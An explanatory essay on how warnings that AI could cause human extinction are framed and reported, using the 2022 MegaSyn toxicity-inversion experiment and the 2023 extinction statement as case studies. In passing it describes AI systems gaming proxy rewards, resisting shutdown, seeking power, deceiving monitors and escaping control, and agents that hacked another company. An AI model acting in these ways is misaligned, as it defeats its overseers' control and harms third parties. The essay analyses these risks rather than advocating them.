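# How warnings that bad actors could use AI to cause human extinction reach the public

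## What the warnings claim and what framing means

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity predate most of the technology they concern. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted in 1951 that intelligent machines would at some stage take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the idea at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

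A separate worry is that terrorists, criminals or governments will use AI as a weapon. News reports often combine the two, explaining how AI could kill everyone by describing someone who misuses it. Whether this is fair depends on the original warning, because warnings differ in both the size and the cause of the harm they describe.

### How much harm

Extinction means that every human dies. A catastrophe is very large harm that falls short of that. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order as examples of its scale. He counts extinction as the extreme end of catastrophe, as many researchers do, but news readers do better to keep the words apart, because a catastrophe could leave billions of people alive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview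 of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put the toll of the Black Death at 200 million, which they scale up to four billion deaths today. A pandemic on that scale would leave roughly half of humanity alive.

"Existential risk" is the hardest of these terms to report accurately. In ordinary English it sounds like a threat to existence, and journalists often use it that way. Researchers use it more broadly. Chin uses it to mean a risk to humanity's long-term potential, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it for any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. That includes extinction, but also a permanent dystopia in which people live under a tyranny they can never remove. A reporter who replaces "existential" with "extinction" may therefore change the claim.

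Researchers also blur the line between mass death and extinction. In their pages on bioterrorism, Hendrycks and colleagues begin by calling engineered pandemics a possible existential threat. They argue that the attacker has the advantage because a disease spreads faster than a defence, citing the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, which infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection. They then write of "millions, perhaps billions" of deaths and close on "global catastrophe". Their illustrative story, in which an extremist group designs a virus with a leaked AI system, ends with millions dead and the outcome open. They don't explain in those pages how an attack that kills millions would go on to kill everyone.

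Chin writes that researchers mostly state the extinction warnings in vague terms and rarely explain how today's systems would lead to extinction. His own pathway for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ends at mass injury and loss of life, short of extinction. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave few details in their bioterrorism story to avoid giving anyone ideas. That is a decent reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the most important step.

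### Who or what causes it

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the dangers into four categories by cause. Theirs is one of many classifications, and Chin, who reviewed a good number of them, found the choice of categories fairly subjective.

Malicious use, or misuse, is when a bad actor, which can be a person, group or state, deliberately uses AI to cause harm. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" opens its discussion of misuse with an attack from before modern AI. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, hoping to bring about the end of the world. So at least one group has wanted something like extinction and lacked the means. The paper warns that AI will give more people the means, and that a single attacker is enough. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people can now create new pathogens, and predicts that AI assistants will multiply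 that number. It also describes misuse by governments and companies that use AI to entrench their own power.

In an AI race, armies and companies that fear falling behind may hand decisions to systems they have not properly tested, even though none of them wants the result. Organisational failure covers accidents like those that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor and the space shuttle *Challenger*. With AI, a laboratory might let a dangerous system leak or ignore its own safety staff.

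The last risk is rogue AI, a system that causes harm by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The argument does not assume that the system is conscious or hates anyone. Developers train systems towards goals they can measure, which often differ from what the developers want. In 2016 OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, trained a program on a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle three targets endlessly because this scored more than finishing the race. A more capable system might also gather money or computing power, or resist shutdown, because these things help with almost any task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which cannot fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. Yann LeCun, another prominent computer scientist, answers that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless people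 program one in. They disagree about whether such a drive can arise as a by-product of other goals. Hendrycks and colleagues call their own premises "plausible but not certain".

Small-scale examples now exist outside games. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had intended to use them against Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised only afterwards that its agents were responsible.

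Some cases fall between misuse and rogue AI. A month after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, somebody used it to run an autonomous program called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity and establish global dominance. The program collected research on nuclear weapons, posted some tweets and got no further. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under malicious use but also call it a rogue AI, because they define a rogue AI as one that pursues goals against "our interests", meaning humanity's. If cases are classified by the intentions of the person in charge, ChaosGPT is misuse, because it was doing what its owner had told it to do.

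The boundary becomes harder to draw with a more capable system. A person might deliberately release an agent and then be unable to steer or recall it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could end in mass destruction even if nobody told the agent to harm people. The motives they list for such a release include resentment at losing a job to AI, the belief that machines ought to succeed us, and affection for a chatbot. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, has imagined a ruler like Vladimir Putin giving an AI ambitious goals. A journalist with room for only one cause could truthfully attribute the disaster to either the person or the machine.

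### What a frame is

Communication researchers call that choice framing. In Entman's often-cited definition, from *Framing* (1993), to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text. A frame can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is American reporting of foreign affairs during the Cold War, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

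What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman argues that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented the choice as war soon or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was almost absent from the debate because the politicians journalists covered were not proposing it.

The same thing can happen with a warning about AI. Here are two invented news items with the same first sentence:

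> AI could wipe out humanity, scientists warn. Terrorists with no training in biology could use a chatbot to create a virus deadlier than any in history.

> Scientists warn that AI could wipe out humanity. A system more capable than its makers could pursue a goal they never meant to give it and stop them from switching it off.

| Entman's four functions | Terrorist as the cause | Machine as the cause |
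|---|---|---|
| Problem | More people can kill on a huge scale | People lose control of a powerful system |
| Cause | A group that wants mass death | Goals that the developers failed to set or check properly |
| Moral judgement | The terrorists are evil, and the company was careless about its customers | The company was reckless to build something it could not control |
| Remedy | Limits on access, identity checks, screening of orders for genetic material | Alignment research, an off-switch, a pause in development |

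Most of the remedies come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who list them separately for misuse and for rogue AI. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, demanded the pause in an open letter in March 2023.

A reader persuaded by the first item has little reason to support alignment research, because a terrorist would want an AI that reliably does as it is told. The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit where Hendrycks and his co-authors worked, wrote in its newsletter that some people would still want to do harm with AI even if we knew how to control it. A reader persuaded by the second item will see that identity checks on customers do nothing about a system that goes wrong inside the company that built it.

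Some of the remedies overlap. Legal liability for developers would discourage both kinds of carelessness, and screening genetic orders would also hinder a rogue system that tried to obtain a pathogen. Other remedies conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments trying to keep AI away from terrorists might restrict control of it to a few trusted parties, which could lead to a lasting tyranny.

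### Emphasis frames and equivalence frames

Researchers use "framing" for two different things, which Druckman (2001) separates in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*. One is the equivalence frame, which restates the same facts in other words. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first programme would certainly save 200, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Of those asked, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When another group read the same programmes described by deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die", only 22 per cent chose it.

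An emphasis frame stresses some relevant facts over others. For instance, people asked about a Ku Klux Klan rally may answer differently when it is presented as a free speech issue than when it is presented as a public safety issue. The two versions are not logically equivalent, so someone who changes their answer may have good reason.

Warnings about terrorists using AI and warnings about runaway machines are emphasis frames, because they describe different events. Equivalence frames describe the same thing in different words, such as "a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" and "a 90 per cent chance that it does not". If readers reacted differently to those two statements, the wording alone would be responsible. If they want different laws after reading about terrorists than after reading about runaway machines, they may be reasoning from what they have read. Druckman reached a similar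 conclusion about the research as a whole, finding isolated cases of incompetence but otherwise citizens who used frames sensibly.

A headline that replaces "catastrophic" with "extinction" belongs to neither type. It makes a different and much larger factual claim.

The frame an article uses doesn't determine what the reader takes away. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) write that framing effects depend heavily on what the audience already believes, and Druckman distinguishes frames in communication, which a speaker chooses, from frames in thought, which are in a person's mind. A reader who grew up with films about killer robots may see "AI could wipe out humanity" and think of robots, even if the rest of the article is about terrorists.

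### Agenda-setting

Coverage can also matter without changing anyone's mind about causes. Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important, rather than on what they think about them. In the founding study, published in 1972, the American communication researchers McCombs and Shaw described a survey from the 1968 presidential campaign. They had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. They compared the answers with the content of the news and concluded that voters "apparently" learn in direct proportion to the emphasis the media place on the issues. Their caution is sensible, because a match between coverage and concern does not by itself show which one led to the other.

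Later work blurred the line between agenda-setting and framing. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field moved from studying which issues the news makes prominent to studying which attributes, or features, of an issue it makes prominent. The simpler distinction is still useful for AI. A year of headlines about extinction might move AI up the public's list of worries but leave people just as divided over whether to fear terrorists using AI or AI itself. Counts of news stories help researchers study how coverage affects the level of concern, and experiments with different wordings help them study how it affects what people fear.

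### From research paper to opinion poll

A typical warning starts in a research paper. A campaign group or a company restates it on a web page or in a press statement, a news agency reports it, editors write headlines for the agency's story, and eventually a pollster asks the public about it. The wording can change at each stage, and some changes happen before any journalist is involved.

The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, its public summary page and the newsletter that launched it describe the program ChaosGPT differently. The paper was already partly a campaign document, since they explain in a footnote that they wrote it for a wide audience, with stories and a simplified style they do not normally use. In the paper, ChaosGPT is "merely a warning", because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. On the summary page, the Center for AI Safety also says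 that the program could not carry out its goals, but adds that it "recruited other AIs", a detail missing from the paper's passage on the case. In the newsletter, ChaosGPT is an agent that somebody created to destroy humanity, and the only reassurance is that such threats have done no harm so far. None of these versions is outrageous, but a reporter who worked from the newsletter alone would not learn how weak the program was.

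News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell the same story to many outlets, so the cause one reporter chooses to name can appear in many newspapers. Each outlet may then write its own headline, which usually has room for the harm but much less for the cause or any conditions attached. Poll questions also tend to be short. If pollsters ask only whether AI could end humanity, respondents have to supply the cause themselves.

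Polls then become evidence in new warnings. The Center for AI Safety opened that same newsletter with a survey of chief executives at a Yale summit, in which 42 per cent agreed that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. It offered the figure as a sign that global leaders were concerned. Most business leaders are not AI researchers, and many of them had probably heard the idea in the news, like everyone else.

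## Chemical weapons: the 2022 drug-discovery experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines, mostly for rare diseases. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, had never considered the question. The demonstration he prepared with his colleague Fabio Urbina has since become a stock example in warnings about AI, including warnings about extinction, though it provides little evidence for those.

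### What the company did

The company owns a program called MegaSyn, which invents molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule gains points if other models predict that it will act on the disease, and loses points if they predict that it will be toxic. Ekins and Urbina reversed the second rule, so that predicted toxicity earned points too, and steered the program towards substances like VX, a nerve agent so potent that a few salt-sized grains can kill a person. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these. Many of the others were new, and the models predicted that they would be more toxic than VX.

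Urbina and Ekins wrote up the work with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. Their short comment appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They withheld technical details. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides for later talks, that the editor and reviewers then cut more. He also says that the journal released the comment before telling them.

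They wrote the comment as a "wake-up call" to colleagues in drug discovery and hoped it was not "overly alarmist". They wanted scientific societies to discuss misuse, universities to teach ethics to computing students, and companies to agree on a code of conduct and control who could use their models. They also suggested a hotline for reporting anyone developing poisons. They worried, among other things, that a single attack would ruin their own field's reputation, but they did not mention extinction.

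### What nobody tested

The toxicity figures are predictions, because the researchers never made any of the new molecules. They also did not check whether anyone could make them. They report that the new molecules were quite unlike the substances in their toxicity data, which were mainly pesticides, environmental poisons and drugs. This is a reason to doubt the predictions, even though it makes the program look inventive, since models of this kind tend to be less reliable on molecules unlike those they were trained on.

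They acknowledged most of these limits, but some of their claims went beyond what the experiment showed. They wrote that "a non-human autonomous creator of a deadly chemical weapon is entirely feasible", but in their own experiment two people chose the goal, and they stopped once the program had produced a list. Some of the exaggeration in later accounts was therefore already in the paper.

Critics focused on the difficulty of turning a list of candidate molecules into a weapon. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to make theoretical possibilities work in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software on this evidence. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns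 Hopkins University, replied in the same article that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that the tools could be misused. He wrote that anyone in the field already knew how to reverse a toxicity model. But toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs, and the models cannot reliably judge whether a molecule is practical to make. He also saw no demand for new nerve agents, because the old ones are lethal enough and an attacker who uses a known one can more easily deny responsibility. He expected that any new rules would hinder honest researchers but would not affect a determined state.

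The two sides disagree about whether finding a poison was ever the hard part of a chemical attack. If it was, MegaSyn offers an attacker real uplift, meaning that he can do more with it than with other available means. If the hard parts are making the substance and getting it to the victims, finding poisons faster helps him little. The history favours the critics. Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent that chemists had known for decades, so it did not need a new molecule.

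### How the story changed

The first important word that reports left out was "predicted". King's College London's own press release about Lentzos's work, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), described "40,000 molecules that were highly toxic", though a later paragraph says that nobody had made any of them. Nine days earlier, Hendrix (2022) had been more careful in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, writing that such tools "could potentially" generate weapons.

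Some reports also changed the type of weapon from chemical to biological. Tech Brew, in *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), wrote in the body of its report that the algorithms could easily be turned to developing "bioweapons". Even Scientific American, which gave the critics a fair hearing, sometimes wrote of biological weapons. The researchers had encouraged this by using the phrase "biochemical weapons". The slip makes the danger sound much larger, because some biological weapons are contagious and no chemical weapon is. According to Ekins, by April 2022 he and his colleagues had an invitation to a seminar on "global catastrophic biological risks".

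Interviews spread the story widely. Ekins lists *The Economist*, the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC among the outlets that took an interest, and the White House asked for a briefing. In August 2022 the blurb for a podcast by Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, credited the model with designing "thousands of new biochemical weapons" at least as toxic as VX. The blurb called the molecules weapons and presented their predicted toxicity as fact.

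A month later the story reached a general audience through the American radio programme Radiolab, in *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022). The programme's own evidence contradicted that title. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the presenter Latif Nasser in an interview that what the company had was more like a list of ingredients, and that she found the paper "a little bit too alarmist". Nasser also relayed Ekins's fear that nobody would be able to treat victims of a new agent, although von Csefalvay had argued in April that existing nerve-agent antidotes would work just as well against new nerve agents. Still, the programme gave its sceptic plenty of time, and one presenter said at the end that she would sleep a little better. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's university, George Mason, wrongly credited her with developing the AI when it announced the episode in *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022).

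Media outlets drew opposite lessons from the same six-hour computer run. Mind Matters, in *Researcher Warns* (2022), used the experiment to argue that people should worry about bad actors rather than about AI "taking over". Netflix featured Ekins and his colleagues in *Unknown: Killer Robots* (2023), a documentary about military AI. TV Insider, in *Unknown*, billed the documentary as a look at the technology's "apocalyptic potential". Before the broadcast, Raleigh Magazine (2023) invited readers to find out whether "these nerds" would "kill us all".

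Researchers connected the experiment to extinction. In June 2022, three months after the comment appeared, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed speculative hazards that could contribute to existential risk in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, and put weaponisation first. They wrote that machine learning for drug discovery had already been "successful in pushing the boundaries" of chemical weapons. They did not mention that the toxicity was only predicted and that the molecules existed only on a computer. One version of their text that readers shared online names AlphaFold as the discoverer. AlphaFold is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and it had nothing to do with the experiment.

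Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that destructive uses of AI "could be an on-ramp to other x-risks", making weaponisation a possible first step towards something worse. The Center for AI Safety's list of dangers, which named drug-discovery tools as an example, also began with weaponisation. But the condensed copy that DigitalRosh published as *8 Examples of AI Risk* omits the on-ramp and states that misuse of AI for destructive purposes "poses existential risks". When the BBC reported the 2023 extinction statement, it credited the drug-discovery example to the Center's website. In their longer overview of catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and colleagues put the experiment in their pages on bioterrorism, shortly after a warning about pandemics that might kill billions.

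Other campaigners and teachers shortened the story in similar ways. The Future of Life Institute wrote in a set of policy recommendations, *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, that the work had shown AI could generate "thousands of novel chemical weapons". Its page *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* listed the work under "Bio-weapons". CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, kept "potentially toxic" in its textbook but then said that some of the molecules "were more deadly" than known chemical weapons. Few of these changes look deliberate, since each writer was summarising the work in a sentence or two and the qualifications were the easiest words to cut.

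### What scientists have said since

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug design, gives the clearest later account of the experiment. According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a design tool and how many candidates the search then yields, but not that any particular molecule is toxic. The review treats this ease and the number of candidates as a serious hazard, even if most of the molecules turned out to be harmless. This seems right, although it leaves open how much the hazard adds to what a capable chemist could already do.

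Other papers still cite the experiment in support of claims it did not test. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling the military uses of AI, cites it with the appropriate qualifier "potentially", but places the risk in lowering "barriers to synthesis", a stage the company deliberately did not attempt. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review, calls the research preliminary but discusses it alongside large language models, the technology behind chatbots. MegaSyn was a specialised design program that the company used for its own work, and the experiment predates ChatGPT. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a member of the public could do with a chatbot.

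There has also been disagreement about the remedies. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that good intentions and better training would not be enough to govern dual-use research, meaning work that can serve good or harmful ends. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* takes a more technical approach and examines withholding sensitive data. Its premise is that biology and powerful AI have received most of the attention, and the risks of predictive chemistry too little.

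Ekins refused to give the list of molecules to the White House or to other scientists who asked for it, and Radiolab reported that Urbina kept it encrypted on a computer with no internet connection. In his later slides, Ekins says that publishing led more people to engage with the problem, but he has since questioned whether the work should have happened at all. He also wonders whether the current US administration's attacks on science may be more dangerous than anything AI could do.

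### Why chemical weapons are a weak route to extinction

A nerve agent kills people who come into contact with it, but it does not multiply or cause an infection that victims can pass on. A virus can do both, which is why a single release might in principle start a pandemic. An attacker with a chemical weapon has to make and deliver enough of it to reach every victim, and the substance thins out as it spreads. Killing everyone would mean doing this in every inhabited place on Earth, including remote ones, while the survivors took cover and fought back.

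The largest use of chemical weapons was in the First World War, when industrial states with armies and chemists used gas for years. Asimov Press's *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* puts the number of wounded and dead at more than a million. This was a catastrophe, but it came nowhere near ending humanity.

A deadlier molecule would do little to change this. VX dates from the 1950s and already kills in tiny amounts. According to Radiolab, the United States kept a stockpile of it until March 2022, the month the comment appeared. If extreme toxicity were enough to threaten humanity, the threat would be about seventy years old and AI would not have created it. Having 40,000 designs would not help an attacker much either. A variety of poisons might confuse the people trying to identify them, but it would not make any of them spread farther.

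Defenders of the example can argue that a chemical attack might lead to a larger catastrophe. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about cyberattacks in *Catastrophic AI misuse*. It thinks they could not approach extinction alone but might give attackers access to nuclear or biological weapons. A chemical attack might likewise start a war that became nuclear, but the nuclear weapons would then cause most of the deaths, and the drug-discovery experiment gives no information about how likely such a war is. A better defence is that people might redirect biological design tools as easily as Ekins and Urbina redirected theirs. This concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from biology.

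The experiment is a very clear example of misuse. The owners of MegaSyn, a tool built for medicine, changed its aim to producing poisons. No rogue AI was involved, although a reader who hears only that an AI "invented" 40,000 poisons could easily imagine a machine that wanted to make them. The researchers therefore proposed controls on people, such as restricted access and ethical training. Alignment research would have made no difference, because MegaSyn already did what its users wanted.

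Judging chemical weapons by whether they could cause extinction can make them look unimportant. *The weapons of mass destruction AI*, an opinion article from February 2026, criticizes some AI companies for giving no details about chemical attacks or improvised explosives, even though they publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic. The article puts "lesser" in quotation marks when it calls these "lesser" threats, and says they could still kill many people and devastate communities.

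## The 2023 extinction statement and how it was reported

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a warning of 22 words. In a single sentence, it called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside other dangers to whole societies, and named pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award for work that led to today's AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems.

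Those 22 words are the whole text, and they contain nothing about how AI would kill everyone, who would be to blame, how likely it is or when it might happen. In Entman's terms, the signatories defined a problem but gave no cause or moral judgement, and the only remedy they proposed was to make the problem a priority. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree with it. A signatory who feared terrorists and one who feared runaway machines could both sign it without settling their differences. In a preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

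The organisers changed the claim slightly when they presented it to the press. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had only asked for AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, which a person can support while thinking extinction by AI much less likely. In the same press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, appeared to treat misuse and extinction as separate problems. He listed malicious use among the "immediate" risks, and said that governments also had to confront the possibility that future AIs would threaten human existence.

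Several reporters found the warnings vague. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), observed that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining" how AI would cause disruption on the scale they feared. CBS News, in *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*, made the same complaint about the statement, and The Week, in *How could AI cause human extinction?*, called its message "foreboding, but also vague".

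### How reporters filled the gap

In an email to CBS, Hendrycks described "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI". He wrote that malicious actors might create biological weapons deadlier than any natural pandemic, or deliberately release a rogue AI to attack humanity. Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that his list also covered misinformation and people's growing dependence on AI. "Societal-scale" is a broader term than "extinction" because it includes disasters that most people would survive.

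The Week nevertheless used the email as the first of three answers to the question in its headline. The second quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who feared that "evil people" would use AI to find unknown security flaws or discover new kinds of biology. He did not mention extinction in those remarks. Only the third answer, from the science writer Tom Chivers, ends with everyone dead, and it involves no bad actor. In his example, people build an AI to rid the world of cancer, and it fires nuclear missiles because killing everyone would destroy every cancer cell.

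Other journalists went to the Center's website, which then listed eight dangers from AI. The BBC printed four of them as "possible disaster scenarios" in *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. Reynolds (2023) wrote an explainer, *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction*, for the Press Association, Britain's national news agency. His first answer to the question of how AI could lead to human extinction was chemical weapons and aerial combat. The Independent ran the piece and repeated that answer in the line under its headline.

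Allen's Daily Mail article, *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'*, discussed chemical weapons together with fake news. *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, a report from the American public radio network NPR that MPR News carried, was about machines taking control. CNN devoted an edition of its media newsletter to the statement.

| Report | How AI might end humanity | Who or what causes it | Objection printed |
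|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Chemical weapons; misinformation; surveillance and censorship; dependence on machines | Repressive regimes for surveillance; otherwise nobody in particular | LeCun, Narayanan and Renieris, with a reply from Hendrycks |
| Reynolds, Press Association | Chemical weapons and aerial combat, then badly aligned AI, dependence and deception | Unnamed makers of weapons, then the AI | None |
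| Allen, Daily Mail | Fake news that starts a war; chemical weapons; AI that competes with humanity | "The technology", and a rival machine in a warning from Elon Musk | Aitken and Maldonado |
| MPR News, from NPR | AI more intelligent and powerful than people takes control | The AI | None, though Hendrycks discusses present harms |
| CNN, media newsletter | No mechanism | The technology, in general terms | None |

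The BBC and the Press Association both reported that AI "could be weaponised" without saying who would do it. In the 2022 paper behind the Center's list, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that "malicious actors" could repurpose AI. Without that phrase, a reader cannot tell whether a terrorist makes the chemical weapon or an AI does so on its own. Allen's wording, that the technology "could spark war", also leaves out who would misuse it. Editors who meant to warn about people misusing AI could easily have left readers thinking the danger was AI acting on its own.

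Reynolds and Allen also differed over what Hinton had said when he left Google earlier that month. Reynolds reported his warning that AI could end humanity "in the wrong hands", while Allen reported his warning that the tools he had helped create could end civilisation and didn't mention whose hands they might be in.

News outlets reported two different accounts of weaponisation, both from the Center for AI Safety. The BBC reported that chemical weapons were one way AI might end humanity, while NPR and CNN quoted a Twitter thread in which Hendrycks named malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as urgent risks separate from extinction.

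The writer of CNN's newsletter accused news organisations of treating the statement as "just another headline" and pointed out that some had left it off their homepages. He compared this with the first weeks of COVID-19, when newsrooms watched the virus spread without grasping how serious it was. But the newsletter contains no explanation of how extinction would happen, apart from an image of computer technology reaching "escape velocity". Its only independent expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, asked whether anyone needed more evidence that AI's harm could be as big as nuclear war. An editor deciding how much space to give the story might reasonably have wanted more evidence.

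### What the reports left out

The Center has since replaced its 2023 web page, but DigitalRosh's condensed copy preserves the eight headings: weaponisation, misinformation, proxy gaming, enfeeblement, value lock-in, emergent goals, deception and power-seeking behaviour. The BBC used four of them and left out proxy gaming, emergent goals, deception and power-seeking behaviour, the four in which the AI itself is the source of the danger.

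The boat-racing program is an example of proxy gaming, and power-seeking is the tendency to gather money or computing power to pursue other goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika had explained the other two, emergent goals and deception, in 2022. Emergent goals are aims that appear in a complex system although nobody put them there. To illustrate deception, Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that Volkswagen had programmed engines to reduce emissions only when someone was monitoring them. An AI might likewise behave well until its monitors had cleared it and then permanently escape human control.

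Because of these omissions, the BBC's story did not explain why a very intelligent machine would be dangerous. It did report that Hinton had earlier warned about super-intelligent AI, and that OpenAI wanted an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

Reynolds kept more of the risks that come from AI itself, including deception and AI that might become dangerous if it is not "aligned with human values". Hendrycks and Mazeika have a similar sentence, but theirs concerns AIs that have already acquired substantial power, and without that power it is hard to see why poor alignment would be deadly. As examples of what could be done, Reynolds gave the Center's own research, such as removing dangerous behaviours from AI and training it to behave morally. That research would do little about the chemical weapons he had put first.

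Even the complete list would not have explained how AI could cause extinction. Hendrycks and Mazeika were writing about existential risk in the broad sense that researchers use. In their account, enfeeblement leads to a world where people have lost their skills and much of their control over the future, and value lock-in can lead to a regime that people probably cannot overcome. DailyAI, a news site, described the same dangers and wrote that enfeeblement might end with humanity no longer creating new knowledge. People survive in all of these outcomes. Journalists presented a list of ways to ruin humanity's future as a list of ways to kill everyone. The mistake was easy to make because the list and the extinction statement were on the same website.

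Misinformation is the oddest item, because false stories do not kill people directly. Allen's report had an alarming headline, but it was the only one of the five to explain how misinformation could lead to deaths. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College in London, told the Mail that AI could produce disinformation convincing enough to turn a conflict into a nuclear war. Such a war could kill huge numbers of people, although some might survive. The Mail's subheading, "Threat 'as bad as nuclear war'", is less well supported. Nobody in the article uses those words, and the closest remark is Krueger's, that future AI systems "may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons".

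The five reports also give no probabilities. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika had called their eight hazards "speculative" and acknowledged that people often thought the risk of an existential catastrophe was low. Some estimates were in single digits over the next century, which would still have been alarming.

After the statement, staff at the Center for AI Safety gave a fuller explanation in *AI Safety Newsletter 11*, where they asked "why exactly is AI such a risk?" and offered the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues as the answer. The Center's *AI Risk* page now follows the four causes in that paper. Malicious use still comes first, though the leading example is now an engineered pandemic instead of chemical weapons, so a journalist skimming the page would still read about bad actors before rogue AI.

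### The objections

The BBC quoted three critics. Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had tweeted that AI researchers mostly reacted to "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, had told the BBC earlier that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to cause such disasters, and that talk of them had drawn attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Elizabeth Renieris, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, worried more about biased automated decisions that nobody can contest, misinformation "fracturing reality", and wealth passing from the public to a few private companies.

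Narayanan's point about current AI does not address the signatories' concern, which was about future systems. His point about attention is a relevant objection if it is true, and researchers have since tested this distraction hypothesis on readers. The BBC report presents misinformation both as a way AI might end humanity and as one of the present harms that worried Renieris more.

Hendrycks told the BBC that people should not set present and future risks against each other, because work on today's problems can help with tomorrow's. In his Twitter thread he called for "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'", and added that it would also be reckless to ignore present harms. This principle is sensible for a government with many officials, but less convincing for a front page or a minister's diary, where space is short.

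Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the Mail that the story of an AI surpassing humans was unrealistic and "a deception from the real risks" (she probably said "distraction"). Oscar Maldonado, who lectures on AI at the University of Surrey, thought an AI takeover was unlikely with current technology and said the issue was "what we do to each other using AI". He meant this as an objection to the warning, but Allen's main examples were of people using AI against each other, so Maldonado and the reporter had different warnings in mind.

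Critics also questioned the motives behind the warning. The Los Angeles Times didn't mention motive in the headline of its report, *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), but the report's web address includes the question of whether the warning is a marketing ploy. In the following weeks, critics in other outlets suggested that the executives wanted either regulation that suited them or publicity, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru criticised people who had invested billions of dollars in AI companies for focusing on the danger of machines with a will of their own.

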